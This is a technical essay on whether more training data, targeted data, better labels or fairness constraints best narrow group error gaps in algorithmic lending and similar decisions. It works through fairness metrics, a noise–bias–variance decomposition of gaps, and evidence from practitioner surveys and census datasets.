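# Which information makes algorithmic decisions fairer: targeted data, better labels and fairness constraints compared with more data

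## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Algorithmic decision systems are computer models that score people so that an institution can decide whom to lend to, hire, treat or release. A typical user is a consumer lender, which fits a model to its records of past borrowers, uses it to predict whether new applicants will repay, and approves those whose scores are high enough. Suppose an analyst later compares the predictions with what happened and finds that they were wrong more often for one group of applicants than for another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies such differences, would call this a group gap in error rate. The lender has a budget for narrowing the gap and must decide how to spend it.

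The records of past borrowers are the model's training data. They look much like a spreadsheet, with one row for each borrower. Most columns hold features, the facts the lender had when it made its decision, such as income, existing debt or years in the current job. One column holds the label, which here records whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions from the features match the labels as closely as possible. A group is any set of people whose treatment someone wants to compare with that of others, defined by sex, race, age, region or a trait more specific to the task.

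The lender could spend its money on any of these:

- more rows of the same kind, meaning records of further borrowers, sampled in the same way as the first ones
- rows from chosen groups, above all from the group with more errors
- rows that fill a blind spot, a kind of case on which the model errs systematically without signalling doubt (applicants with seasonal income, perhaps, if the old records hold almost none)
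- local data, from the region or branch where the lender will use the model
- better labels, which correct the record of who repaid or come closer to the outcome the lender cares about
- more columns, such as a history of rent payments for the same borrowers
- a fairness constraint, a rule imposed during or after training that limits a chosen group gap

A fairness constraint states what the lender wants but, unlike the other options, adds no facts about borrowers except, usually, a column for group membership so that someone can check the result. Which option helps depends on where the errors come from: noise (error that remains even for the best possible predictor, given the features), model bias (error from a type of model that cannot fit the true pattern), variance (error from relying on one limited sample), or wrong labels.

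*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 agreement between the American consumer finance firm Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax. The NAACP was worried about Upstart's use of educational features, such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They ruled out the standard fairness techniques, apparently because using race to alter a lending model carries legal risk. Instead, they searched through combinations of features for a model that predicted about as well with less disparity. They found one, though it performed somewhat worse, but by then Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think that searching blindly over one kind of change was almost certainly expensive and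 inefficient, and that tools for locating the source of the disparity might have led to a better model sooner.

### Five measures from one table

The Upstart investigators compared approval rates, while the analyst in the first example compared errors. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. Each applicant gets either 0.9 or 0.4, meant as the probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The table assumes we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a lender normally never learns.

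| Score and decision | Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, approved | repays | 72 | 36 |
| 0.9, approved | defaults | 8 | 4 |
| 0.4, refused | would have repaid | 8 | 24 |
| 0.4, refused | would have defaulted | 12 | 36 |

Equal approval rates, which many papers call demographic parity, mean that the lender approves the same share of each group. In this example, it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. The measure does not depend on who repays. The base rate, the share of a group with a positive outcome (here, repayment), is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, so a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would still have a gap of 20 percentage points.

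Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of people with a truly positive outcome in every group. In this case, those are the people who would repay. Group A has 80 such people and the lender approves 72 of them, or 90%. In group B it approves 36 of 60, or 60%. The lender therefore refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 40% in group B.

Equalized odds keeps that requirement and also requires equal approval rates among people with the negative outcome, in this case defaulters. The lender approves 8 of the 20 defaulters in group A (40%) and 4 of the 40 in group B (10%), so it fails the second requirement too. Group A has the higher approval rate among both repayers and defaulters.

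Calibration is a property of the scores rather than the decisions. It holds if, among people with a score of p, a share p has the outcome. Among people who scored 0.9, 72 of 80 in group A and 36 of 40 in group B repay, which is 90% in each group. Among those who scored 0.4, 8 of 20 in group A and 24 of 60 in group B repay, which is 40% in each group, so the model is calibrated for both groups.

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. The lender decides correctly when it approves someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted. It does so 84 times in group A and 72 times in group B, so worst-group accuracy is 72%. Unlike the other measures, it is one group's accuracy rather than a comparison between groups, so treating group A worse cannot raise it.

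### Why the measures conflict

The clash between calibration and the error-based measures is a matter of arithmetic, and it arises whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. For one group, let b be the base rate, t the share of repayers whom the lender approves, f the share of defaulters whom it approves, and q the share of approved applicants who repay. Counting the approved applicants gives q = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f), and rearranging gives

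f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − q)/q.

Everyone the lender approves has the score 0.9, so calibration fixes q at 0.9 in both groups. The middle factor is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B because the base rates differ. If the lender also equalised t by approving creditworthy applicants at the same rate in both groups, f would have to be more than twice as high in group A as in group B. With q the same in both groups, the lender can equalise both t and f only if q = 1, meaning no approved applicant ever defaults, or if it approves nobody.

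When a model can give many different scores, the argument uses average scores. In a calibrated model, the average score equals the base rate b, the share of applicants who repay. Let x be the average score of those who repay and y that of those who default, and require both to be the same in each group. Then b = bx + (1 − b)y, and two different values of b can satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. At a single cut-off, a lender can sometimes equalise both error rates while the scores stay calibrated, but then approved applicants repay at different rates in the two groups. Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters most. Information that improves prediction reduces the conflict, while a fairness constraint can only determine which measure is compromised.

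### What counts as an improvement

Misalignment here means the difference between what a decision system does to different groups and what its owner meant it to do. The lender meant to lend to anyone who would repay, regardless of group, but it refuses 24 such people in group B and 8 in group A, and it approves 12 people who default. A gap between groups is a useful sign of misalignment, but either can occur without the other.

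Suppose the lender picks ten of group A's 80 high-scoring applicants at random and refuses them. On average, nine of the ten would have repaid, so errors in group A rise from 16 to 24, and the gap in error rate falls from 12 points to 4. The gap in approval rate and both gaps that make up equalized odds also narrow. Nobody in group B is better off, and worst-group accuracy is still 72%.

Suppose the lender instead buys rent records that are informative only about group B's low scorers. The records split those 60 people into 30 with a score of 0.7, of whom 21 would repay, and 30 with a score of 0.1, of whom 3 would. The lender approves the first 30. Errors in group B fall from 28 to 16, which matches group A and closes the gap in error rate. Both the first lender and this one could report a narrower gap, but only this one has reduced its misalignment.

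Damage of the first kind can also be unintentional. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studies reweighting, a common adjustment that makes some training rows count more than others. Using simulated data, it finds that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the outcome is more common. It recommends checking error rates for each group, not only parity measures. It also notes that reweighting may correct a harm when labels undercount a group's true cases, as when clinics screen some groups less often.

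### What practitioners try first

When teams try to fix a fairness gap, they tend to collect more data. The main evidence is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), which reports on 35 interviews and an anonymous survey of 267 people working on machine learning products. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, which made it the most common remedy. Those respondents were only 21% of the sample, so the 73% is roughly 41 people out of 56. The paper first appeared in December 2018, so the answers date from that year at the latest. Respondents came through contacts at more than 40 companies and through online communities, and they may well have cared about fairness more than their colleagues did.

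The 73% also covers different kinds of data collection that a lender would pay for separately. "Collecting more training data" could mean adding another million records of the usual kind or a few thousand from one group. Several interviewees wanted the second and did not know how to get it. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and wanted to know which schools to sample without paying to have every essay scored. A developer of image captioning software had customers complaining that it misidentified celebrities from some countries. Adding pictures of those celebrities was difficult because nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

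Teams also did not know how much data to collect. One product manager described the method as "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said that the first estimate was often wrong and that getting an answer could take two weeks. Teams disagreed about whether to start by collecting data. One group working on image captioning did so by default, while another treated it as a last resort because of its cost.

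Many teams could not have filled in a table like the one above, because they did not know who belonged to which group. Of the respondents Holstein and colleagues asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. One team in automated hiring built a program to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided against using it.

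Training in machine learning does not seem to eliminate this vagueness. Black and colleagues gave a lecture on how design choices cause unfair outcomes to 37 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning course, then asked them to trace a harm to its cause and propose a remedy. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed "more comprehensive data collection". The researchers considered these answers correct but unlikely to lead to concrete action.

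Newer work describes practice more fully but does not update the 73%. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Many participants in the early studies had never tested for fairness, whereas many since 2023 have described established in-house procedures. In one small survey, a larger share of respondents called fairness an important concern than in 2019, though the two samples differed. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so most of this evidence is self-reported.

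*Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, a February 2025 preprint by Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, is the closest thing to a newer survey of remedies. It reports how 155 practitioners rated 28 practices for how often people apply them, how much they help and how much effort they take. Only 47 to 56 people rated each practice. The four practices rated as most often applied, including balancing the dataset, all belong to data preparation. Respondents thought balancing helped somewhat less than several practices they used less often. Respondents disagreed about how common it is to select data so that sensitive groups are well represented.

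Balancing in that survey includes resampling, which repeats or drops rows the developer already has. This changes how much each group counts in training but adds no new information about anyone. Resampling is also common in published code. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 20.7% of the projects it examined, all of which use ready-made fairness tools and are on the code-sharing site GitHub. The credit-approval projects among them used several different remedies for the same task, including resampling, fairness constraints and changes to the model's output after training. Nobody appears to have repeated the question behind the 73% on a comparable scale, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track fairness over time do not exist.

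## How a gap between groups splits into noise, model bias and variance

More data of the usual kind, the remedy practitioners try most often, reduces variance but leaves noise unchanged. How far it can narrow a gap in error rate therefore depends on how much of the gap comes from variance. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) offers a way to work this out by splitting each group's error rate into contributions from noise, model bias and variance, then comparing the contributions across groups. The split comes from Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, which deals with prediction error in general rather than fairness.

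### The optimal prediction and the main prediction

If 70% of the applicants who share the same set of features would repay, a lender who knew this would predict repayment for all of them and be wrong 30% of the time. Repayment is the optimal prediction for these applicants, meaning the one with the smallest expected error given their features.

Real lenders do not know the 70% figure. They have a model trained on whichever borrowers happened to be in their records, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. If we drew many samples of the same size and trained a model on each, the most common prediction for these applicants would be what is called the main prediction. If 80% of the models predict repayment, the main prediction is repayment, which matches the optimal prediction.

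For any one set of features, the definitions are then:

- Noise is the probability that the outcome differs from the optimal prediction (0.3 in this example).
- Model bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal prediction, and 0 if they agree (0 in this example).
- Variance is the share of models whose prediction differs from the main prediction (0.2 in this example).

These definitions use zero-one loss, which counts a wrong prediction as 1 and a right one as 0, so the average loss is the error rate.

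### Why some terms carry a minus sign

Adding the three numbers gives 0.5, which is too high. The 80% of models that predict repayment are wrong 30% of the time, and the 20% that predict default are wrong 70% of the time, so the expected error is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The sum overstates the error because two departures from the optimal prediction can cancel out. A model that predicts default when repayment is the optimal prediction is still right about the applicants who do default.

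To correct for this, let s be the share of models that make the optimal prediction and N the noise. Then

expected error = sN + (1 − s)(1 − N) = (2s − 1)N + (1 − s).

The last term, 1 − s, is the share of models that make the other prediction. If the main prediction is optimal, these models are the minority and their share is the variance, V. If the main prediction is not optimal, they are the majority, the variance is s, and 1 − s equals 1 − V. Writing B for model bias covers both cases:

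expected error = (2s − 1)N + B + cV,

where c is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it is not.

Suppose only 20% of the models had predicted repayment. The main prediction would be default, model bias would be 1, and the expected error would be −0.18 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62. Variance now lowers the error, because the models that disagree with the majority make the better prediction. If their share grew to 40%, variance would double and the error would fall to 0.54. More noise can also lower the error. With the share still at 20%, if 60% of these applicants repaid instead of 70%, the error would fall from 0.62 to 0.56, because most of the models predict default.

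Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, regarded negative variance as a shortcoming of earlier decompositions and proposed one that avoids it. In Domingos's version, variance is never negative, but it can reduce the error. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, the error is the sum of the noise, bias and variance terms, all with positive signs.

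### Splitting a gap in error rate

Chen and colleagues average the three terms over everyone in a group, with their weights and signs included. The results are effective contributions, which sum to the group's error rate. The gap in error rate between groups A and B is then

|(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|,

where each letter now stands for an effective contribution. The same formula works for the false negative rate (the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model misses) and the false positive rate. A hypothetical lender might have these figures:

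| | Noise | Model bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Variance accounts for 0.07 of the 0.10 gap, so this lender has good reason to buy more rows, especially from group B. If the noise and variance columns were swapped, both error rates would stay the same, but variance would account for only 0.02 of the gap, and the lender would do better to buy new features.

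The 0.07 is a term in the decomposition, though, and the lender should not expect the gap to narrow by that much. For the applicants of whom 70% repay, the expected error was 0.38, with 0.18 from weighted noise and 0.20 from variance. If a huge sample made all the models predict repayment, the error would fall to 0.30, a drop of 0.08 rather than 0.20, because the weight on noise, 2s − 1, would rise from 0.6 to 1. Where the main prediction is optimal, removing variance reduces the error by (1 − 2N)V, which is much less than V when outcomes are hard to predict.

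Differences between groups in noise, bias and variance can also offset one another, leaving no gap in total error. Suppose groups A and B both have an error rate of 0.20, made up of 0.15 from noise and 0.05 from variance in group A, and 0.05 from noise and 0.15 from variance in group B. If more data halved the variance contributions without changing the noise, the error rates would fall to 0.175 in group A and 0.125 in group B, creating a gap of 5 percentage points.

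### Which remedy acts on which term

More rows of data reduce variance because models trained on larger samples differ less. Chen and colleagues expect unequal variance when a flexible model is trained on groups of different sizes, or on groups whose features vary by different amounts. A lender can also reduce variance without new data by training many models on resampled records and taking a majority vote of their predictions.

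If repayment rises steadily with income in group A but levels off in group B, a straight-line model will fit group A better. A more flexible model reduces this model bias. However, as Domingos explains, more powerful learning methods also tend to have higher variance, so switching to one may help a large group but hurt a group with few rows.

New features reduce noise, which Chen and colleagues treat as the effect of things nobody measured in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* They propose a way to find the people for whom extra measurements would help most. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, one reviewer was sceptical about the practical value of this, suspecting that many real problems already have plenty of data and no good source of further predictive features.

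Which term dominates depends heavily on the kind of model. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, apply the decomposition to large image classifiers. Such classifiers can fit their training images almost perfectly, so model bias is close to zero. Noise is zero by construction, because most image datasets keep only one label per picture and so contain no disagreement. The gap in error rate therefore comes almost entirely from a difference in variance. Consistent with this, the researchers found that adding varied synthetic pictures of the worst-performing groups raised those groups' accuracy on a dataset of celebrity photographs. They expect noise and model bias to dominate instead in simple models trained on small tables of data.

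Some added rows have no labels. A lender might have many old applications with no recorded outcome and let a program guess the labels from similar borrowers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* that such rows reduce variance, add noise and leave model bias unchanged, so they help only if the reduction in variance outweighs the added noise. In their experiments on hospital stays and on survival of the Titanic, adding unlabelled rows quickly reduced the gap in the rate of positive predictions, and then the benefit levelled off. They did not measure the three terms separately. They also use "noise" more loosely than the definition above, since a wrong guess in the training data does not make anyone's real outcome less predictable. But it can move the main prediction away from the optimal one, which would count as model bias.

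### When noise differs between groups

Chen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 of their paper that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more model bias or variance than the optimal predictor.

The optimal predictor makes the optimal prediction for everyone, so it has no model bias or variance, and its gap equals the difference in noise between the groups. Because that difference is not zero, a model with a gap of zero must depart from the optimal predictor somewhere, and any departure counts as model bias or variance.

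No model that uses the same features can have a lower overall error rate in a group than that group's noise. If two groups have equal error rates, that rate must therefore be at least as high as the noise in the noisier group, even if a model could make fewer errors in the other group.

Suppose the lender's scores of 0.9 and 0.4 are the applicants' true probabilities of repayment given the lender's features. Then the error rates of 16% in group A and 28% in group B are entirely noise, and so is the gap of 12 percentage points. To close the gap by refusing high scorers in group A at random, the lender would have to refuse 15 of them, which would add 12 errors on average. Chen and colleagues count randomised corrections of this kind as added variance. The rent records instead closed the gap by cutting group B's noise to 16%.

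The proposition also covers false negative rates, but closing a gap in those rates doesn't have to make anyone in group A worse off. The lender could approve more people in group B, although more loans would then go unpaid.

According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for enforcing fairness offset a difference in noise with a difference in model bias or variance. They think this makes sense only when the model is close to optimal and nobody can measure anything else that would help. In later work, "aleatoric discrimination" means the part of a gap that comes from noise, and "epistemic discrimination" means the part that comes from modelling.

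### Estimating variance and model bias

Variance is the easiest term to estimate. An analyst can imitate fresh samples by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows at random from the training data, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is as large as the original. The analyst makes several datasets this way, trains a model on each, and compares the models' predictions for the same held-out people. The differences show how much the predictions depend on the sample.

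*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of 101 models at a time. On COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending, the models split almost evenly over nearly a quarter of the people, so the decision about each of them was close to a coin toss. But the models disagreed by nearly the same amount in the two racial groups. Variance that large means many errors for both groups, but it need not create much of a gap between them. On the Adult dataset of incomes from the American census, the models disagreed more about men than about women.

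The same experiments give reason to doubt many published gaps. Chen and colleagues define the gap as an average over possible training samples, but most studies measure it on only a few models. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models could have very different error rates for the same group. When they let models vote and set aside the people on whom the models disagreed most, error rates were nearly equal between groups on almost all the benchmarks, with Adult one of two exceptions. Setting people aside makes the remaining predictions look better, but somebody still has to decide the cases set aside. On Adult, the error rate among those cases was close to 40% in one version of the method, compared with 17% for ordinary single models.

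Cooper and colleagues also criticise the decomposition directly, pointing out that Chen and colleagues never measured variance in their experiments and that the main prediction is fragile when models are almost evenly split. If 51 of 101 models make the optimal prediction, model bias is 0 and variance contributes about 0.495. If one of those 51 changes its answer, model bias becomes 1 and variance contributes about −0.495. The chance of an error barely changes, but its split between bias and variance is very different. Cooper and colleagues instead count how often two models disagree, which is more stable but doesn't separate error into noise, bias and variance.

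Model bias is harder to estimate because doing so requires the optimal prediction, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two types of model trained on the same features, reasoning that the noise cancels out. This is correct for squared error, but for error rates the cancellation is only approximate because the weight on noise depends on how often the models make the optimal prediction.

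### Why noise is hard to estimate

If p is the true probability of repayment given an applicant's features, noise is the average, across applicants, of the smaller of p and 1 − p. Noise is hard to estimate because each borrower either repays or does not, and a single outcome gives very little information about p.

Repeated labels would help estimate the noise. In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that when several people label each case and the analyst uses the share of positive labels as p, the noise estimate is too low on average. If p is 0.5 and two people label the case, they agree half the time and the case looks noiseless, so the average estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The shortfall shrinks quickly as labels are added. For a well-known set of images with about 50 labels each, it is at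 most 0.00276, whereas the earlier guarantee allowed an error of up to 0.557. The method works when many people can label the same case, as with images, but a lender sees only one outcome for each loan.

The repeated labels must also be produced in the same way as the labels used to score the model. The original labels for those images in effect describe the full-size pictures, but the people who supplied the 50 or so extra labels saw only shrunken versions. They were so often unsure that the estimated noise exceeded an existing model's error rate, which is impossible if the estimate is right.

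A lender might instead use its model's scores as p, but Ushio and colleagues show that this can misestimate noise even when the scores are calibrated. For example, a model that gives all applicants their group's base rate is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between applicants within a group. In the lender's example, it would put noise at 20% in group A and 40% in group B, a difference of 20 points, when the features really allow 16% and 28%, a difference of 12. Recalibrating the scores by a standard method gives the right answer with enough data if the original scores rank applicants correctly, but that is also an assumption about probabilities nobody observes.

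An analyst also cannot safely estimate noise by waiting for the error rate to stop falling, or by extending a learning curve to find where it would stop. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that, for any learning method, there are populations for which its error approaches the best possible rate arbitrarily slowly. Every estimate of noise therefore relies on some assumption about the population. Researchers had done little to test these assumptions on real data by 2021, when Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that researchers usually compared the estimators on synthetic data for which they knew the answer.

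### Noise in the Adult census data

Chen and colleagues tried three estimators on the Adult dataset, which has 32,561 rows and a label for whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a margin of 6.9 points either way.

| Method | Men | Women |
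|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.001 to 0.040 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 0.29 | at most 0.13 |

The nearest-neighbour method estimates noise from how often people with similar features have different labels. Its ranges for men and women do not overlap, so Chen and colleagues suggest that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. All three methods give a higher upper bound for men than for women.

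The estimated noise levels are much less convincing. The Bhattacharyya method, which estimates how far the features of high and low earners overlap, puts noise for men at 0.040 or less, while the nearest-neighbour method puts it at 0.10 or more, so at least one must be wrong. The nearest-neighbour bounds are guaranteed only with unlimited data, and with 105 columns even a person's closest neighbour may not be very similar. The estimates are decent evidence that incomes were harder to predict for men, but weak evidence of how many of the 8.5 points no model could remove.

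Even a real difference in noise does not necessarily mean that useful features are missing for men. In Adult, 30% of men and 10% of women earned more than $50,000, so guessing "no" for everybody would be wrong three times as often for men. The sceptical NeurIPS reviewer said of Chen and colleagues' hospital data that a group may be easier to predict simply because its base rate is closer to zero or one. The reviewer also objected to their calling every gap in error rate "discrimination". A model that predicts who will become an American football quarterback makes more errors about men only because no woman has played in the professional league.

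On the Adult dataset, the choice of error measure changes which group has worse results. The random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, but its overall error rate was lower for women.

### Wrong labels and changed populations

All three terms are measured against the recorded label, even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels outside their analysis. Suppose clerks sometimes record a repaid loan as a default. Random mistakes would look like noise, and a lender could spend heavily on new features when it needed to correct its records. But if one branch records every late payment as a default and mostly serves group B, the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. Estimated noise could then be low, and the model could have almost no error against the lender's records while refusing people who would repay.

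The decomposition also assumes that the imagined training samples come from the same population as the people the model will score. Chen and colleagues make this assumption again when they estimate the value of more data. A lender that buys records from another region may reduce variance, because the sample is larger, but increase model bias for local applicants, because the main prediction moves towards the other region's pattern. Buying rows only from group B also changes the population that a shared model learns from, so it can alter predictions for group A.

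## Adding more data of the same kind

A lender that collects more records in the same way as before doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, choose between fairness measures, or take the legal risk of using race in its model. The extra records also usually reduce errors in every group, whereas a fairness constraint may increase errors in one of them. Because the new records come from the same source as the old ones, they describe the same population, which may not be true of records merged from several hospitals or regions.

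Chen and colleagues also argue that part of the gap in a model trained on little data comes from the small sample and will shrink as records accumulate. A lender that imposes a constraint early may therefore give up accuracy to remove a gap that more data would have partly closed. Rows from one group can also improve predictions for another. When the researchers trained a separate model for each group in preliminary tests, error rates rose in both groups, because each model had fewer rows and none from the other group.

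### Learning curves for two groups

How much more data would help depends on the learning curve, which plots a model's error against the number of training rows. For many kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, the curve for large samples roughly follows

error = a·n^(−b) + d,

where n is the number of rows. The first term shrinks as n grows, with a setting its size and b how fast it shrinks. The limit, d, is the error that remains with unlimited data. It consists of noise and any model bias that extra rows do not remove.

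Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve for each group, where n is the number of rows from that group. The curves leave out what a group gains from other groups' rows, but this omission matters little as long as all groups grow in proportion. Suppose a lender has 9,000 rows from group A and 1,000 from group B. Both groups have a = 1 and b = 0.5, but the limit is 0.10 for group A and 0.14 for group B.

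| Rows from A and B | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.172 | 0.061 |
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 0.103 | 0.150 | 0.047 |
| 900,000 and 100,000 | 0.101 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| unlimited | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.040 |

The first tenfold increase takes 90,000 new rows and narrows the gap by 1.4 percentage points. The next takes 900,000 and narrows it by less than half a point. Adding more data of the same kind never brings the gap below 4 points, the difference between the two limits.

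More data can also widen the gap between groups while reducing errors in both. Suppose the groups are the same size and a is 2 in group A instead of 1. With 1,000 rows from each group, the error rates are 0.163 and 0.172, a gap of less than 1 percentage point. With 10,000 rows from each, they are 0.12 and 0.15, a gap of 3 percentage points.

The lender would like to know d before paying for more rows, but Chen and colleagues warn that d is hard to estimate because the shrinking term dominates at practical sample sizes. Suppose the lender measures group B's error with 250, 500 and 1,000 rows. The curve in the table gives 20.3%, 18.5% and 17.2%, and a second curve, with a = 0.437, b = 0.264 and a limit of 0.10, matches all three to within 0.2 points. An error rate measured on 2,000 people typically varies by about 0.8 points by chance, so the lender could not tell the two curves apart. But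 under the second curve, group B has the same limit as group A, so enough data would close the gap.

### Incomes and deaths in hospital

Chen and colleagues measured such curves on the Adult census data. They trained random forests on samples of different sizes, held out at least a fifth of the data for testing, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. This is the best evidence in their paper for collecting more data before trying anything else.

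They then extended the fitted curves to unlimited data and estimated that gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives would remain. Their model trained on 80% of the dataset, about 26,000 rows, already had gaps of 0.060 and 0.078. If the extrapolation is right, unlimited data would remove about a third of the false negative gap and none of the false positive gap. These figures are rough, since the false negative rate for women alone was uncertain by 6.4 points either way.

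The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men without one and 3.3% of the women without one. This gap in false positives probably persists because the base rates differ. High incomes were three times as common among men in these data, so a model that reflects this will give more men high scores, including men who earn less.

A second experiment used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive care patients at one hospital to predict who would die there. Error fell with more data in all five ethnic groups, but only some of the differences between groups shrank. Group size did not determine which groups had the most errors. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates, so death rates do not fully explain the differences in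 error.

### Census data with 32 times as many rows

Adult is a small and old dataset, so its curves might be a poor guide to what happens at a much larger scale. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to a 1994 American census survey and found that the income cut-off of $50,000 was unusually high for its time. It was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost nine in ten people in the last two groups therefore have the same label, which makes their labels easy to predict. An ordinary model predicted the correct label for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. When the researchers moved the cut-off, the gaps and the effects of fairness constraints changed substantially.

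They built replacements from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The five tasks are to predict whether someone has an income above $50,000, has public health insurance, has stayed at the same address, has a job or commutes for more than 20 minutes. The 2018 versions have about 621,000 to 3.2 million rows. Researchers can also train and test on separate years from 2014 to 2018, or on single states.

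To test whether gaps shrink with more data and the passage of time, Ding and colleagues trained the same kind of model, which combines many decision trees, on their reconstruction of the Adult dataset and on the 2018 income data.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| High earners recognised, white | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| High earners recognised, Black | 46.5% | 51.7% |
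| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model recognised more high earners in both groups, but the gap in equal opportunity grew. This is good evidence that a large dataset can have a large gap, but weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the two datasets differ in other ways. They come from different surveys, and $50,000 was worth much less in 2018 than in 1994. About 37% of people in the new data earned more than that, compared with about 24% in the 1994 data. The researchers' own experiments with the cut-off showed that a change like this can alter the gap by itself.

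Another comparison in the same paper keeps the year and task fixed. One model trained on the whole country was 81.7% accurate and predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. Separate models for each state, each trained on a fraction of the rows, were 82.8% accurate overall, with a gap of 16.9 points. Both differences are small, but they favour the smaller training sets. A likely reason is that the relation between people's features and their incomes differs by state, so training by state removes some error that adding rows from other states would not.

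The effect of fairness constraints also varied by state. Adjusting cut-offs to equalise the rate of positive predictions across groups lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. A model that met this constraint in one state could fail to meet it in another. Results varied less over time than between states. When a model trained on 2014 data predicted incomes in later years up to 2018, its accuracy fell slightly but its gap in positive predictions hardly changed.

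Ding and colleagues conjecture that well-tuned models of this kind already come close to the lowest possible error on the new datasets. If so, almost all the remaining error is noise, and adding another million rows with the same columns would barely reduce it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two more recent experiments varied the amount of data within one dataset, which avoids the problem of comparing 1994 with 2018. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, a 2025 paper on how anonymising data affects fairness, includes a test on 10% to 100% of the rows in Adult, COMPAS and the new census income data. Accuracy and the gaps between groups stayed fairly stable, and the choice of anonymisation method mattered much more than the number of rows. Models trained on anonymised records may behave differently from models trained on the original records. A tenth of Adult is still several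 thousand rows, so the result does not rule out the gains that Chen and colleagues found when they started from 1,000.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gradually removed only the disadvantaged group's rows from the training data until none were left. The gap in equal opportunity stayed roughly constant on every dataset. In two cases, including Adult with groups defined by marital status, it narrowed slightly when the group was missing entirely. Removing the group did more damage on NIH, a medical dataset, but the group had supplied nearly half the rows, so the training set also became much smaller.

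If removing a group's rows from the data hardly changes a gap, a shortage of those rows probably isn't the cause. The model may learn a pattern from the other group that works about as well for both, or the gap may come from noise or differing base rates. The result does not apply where the groups follow different patterns, since a model cannot learn a pattern that is absent from its data.

A lender could also try to estimate directly how much of a gap would remain with unlimited data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) defines gaps using the true probability of the outcome given the features, rather than any one model's predictions. For approval rates, it compares the average of these probabilities between groups.

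The true probabilities are unknown, so the method trains two models on part of the data, one to predict the outcome and the other to predict group membership. It then uses the rest of the data to correct the estimated gap for errors in the outcome model, giving more weight to errors on people who probably belong to the group in question. The main error in the corrected estimate is proportional to the product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either model is right. In simulations, the method produced fewer false alarms about unfairness in the population than the usual practice of testing one trained model. It can still fail when samples are small or the models are wrong, and a lender would most want to know whether to collect more data in those cases.

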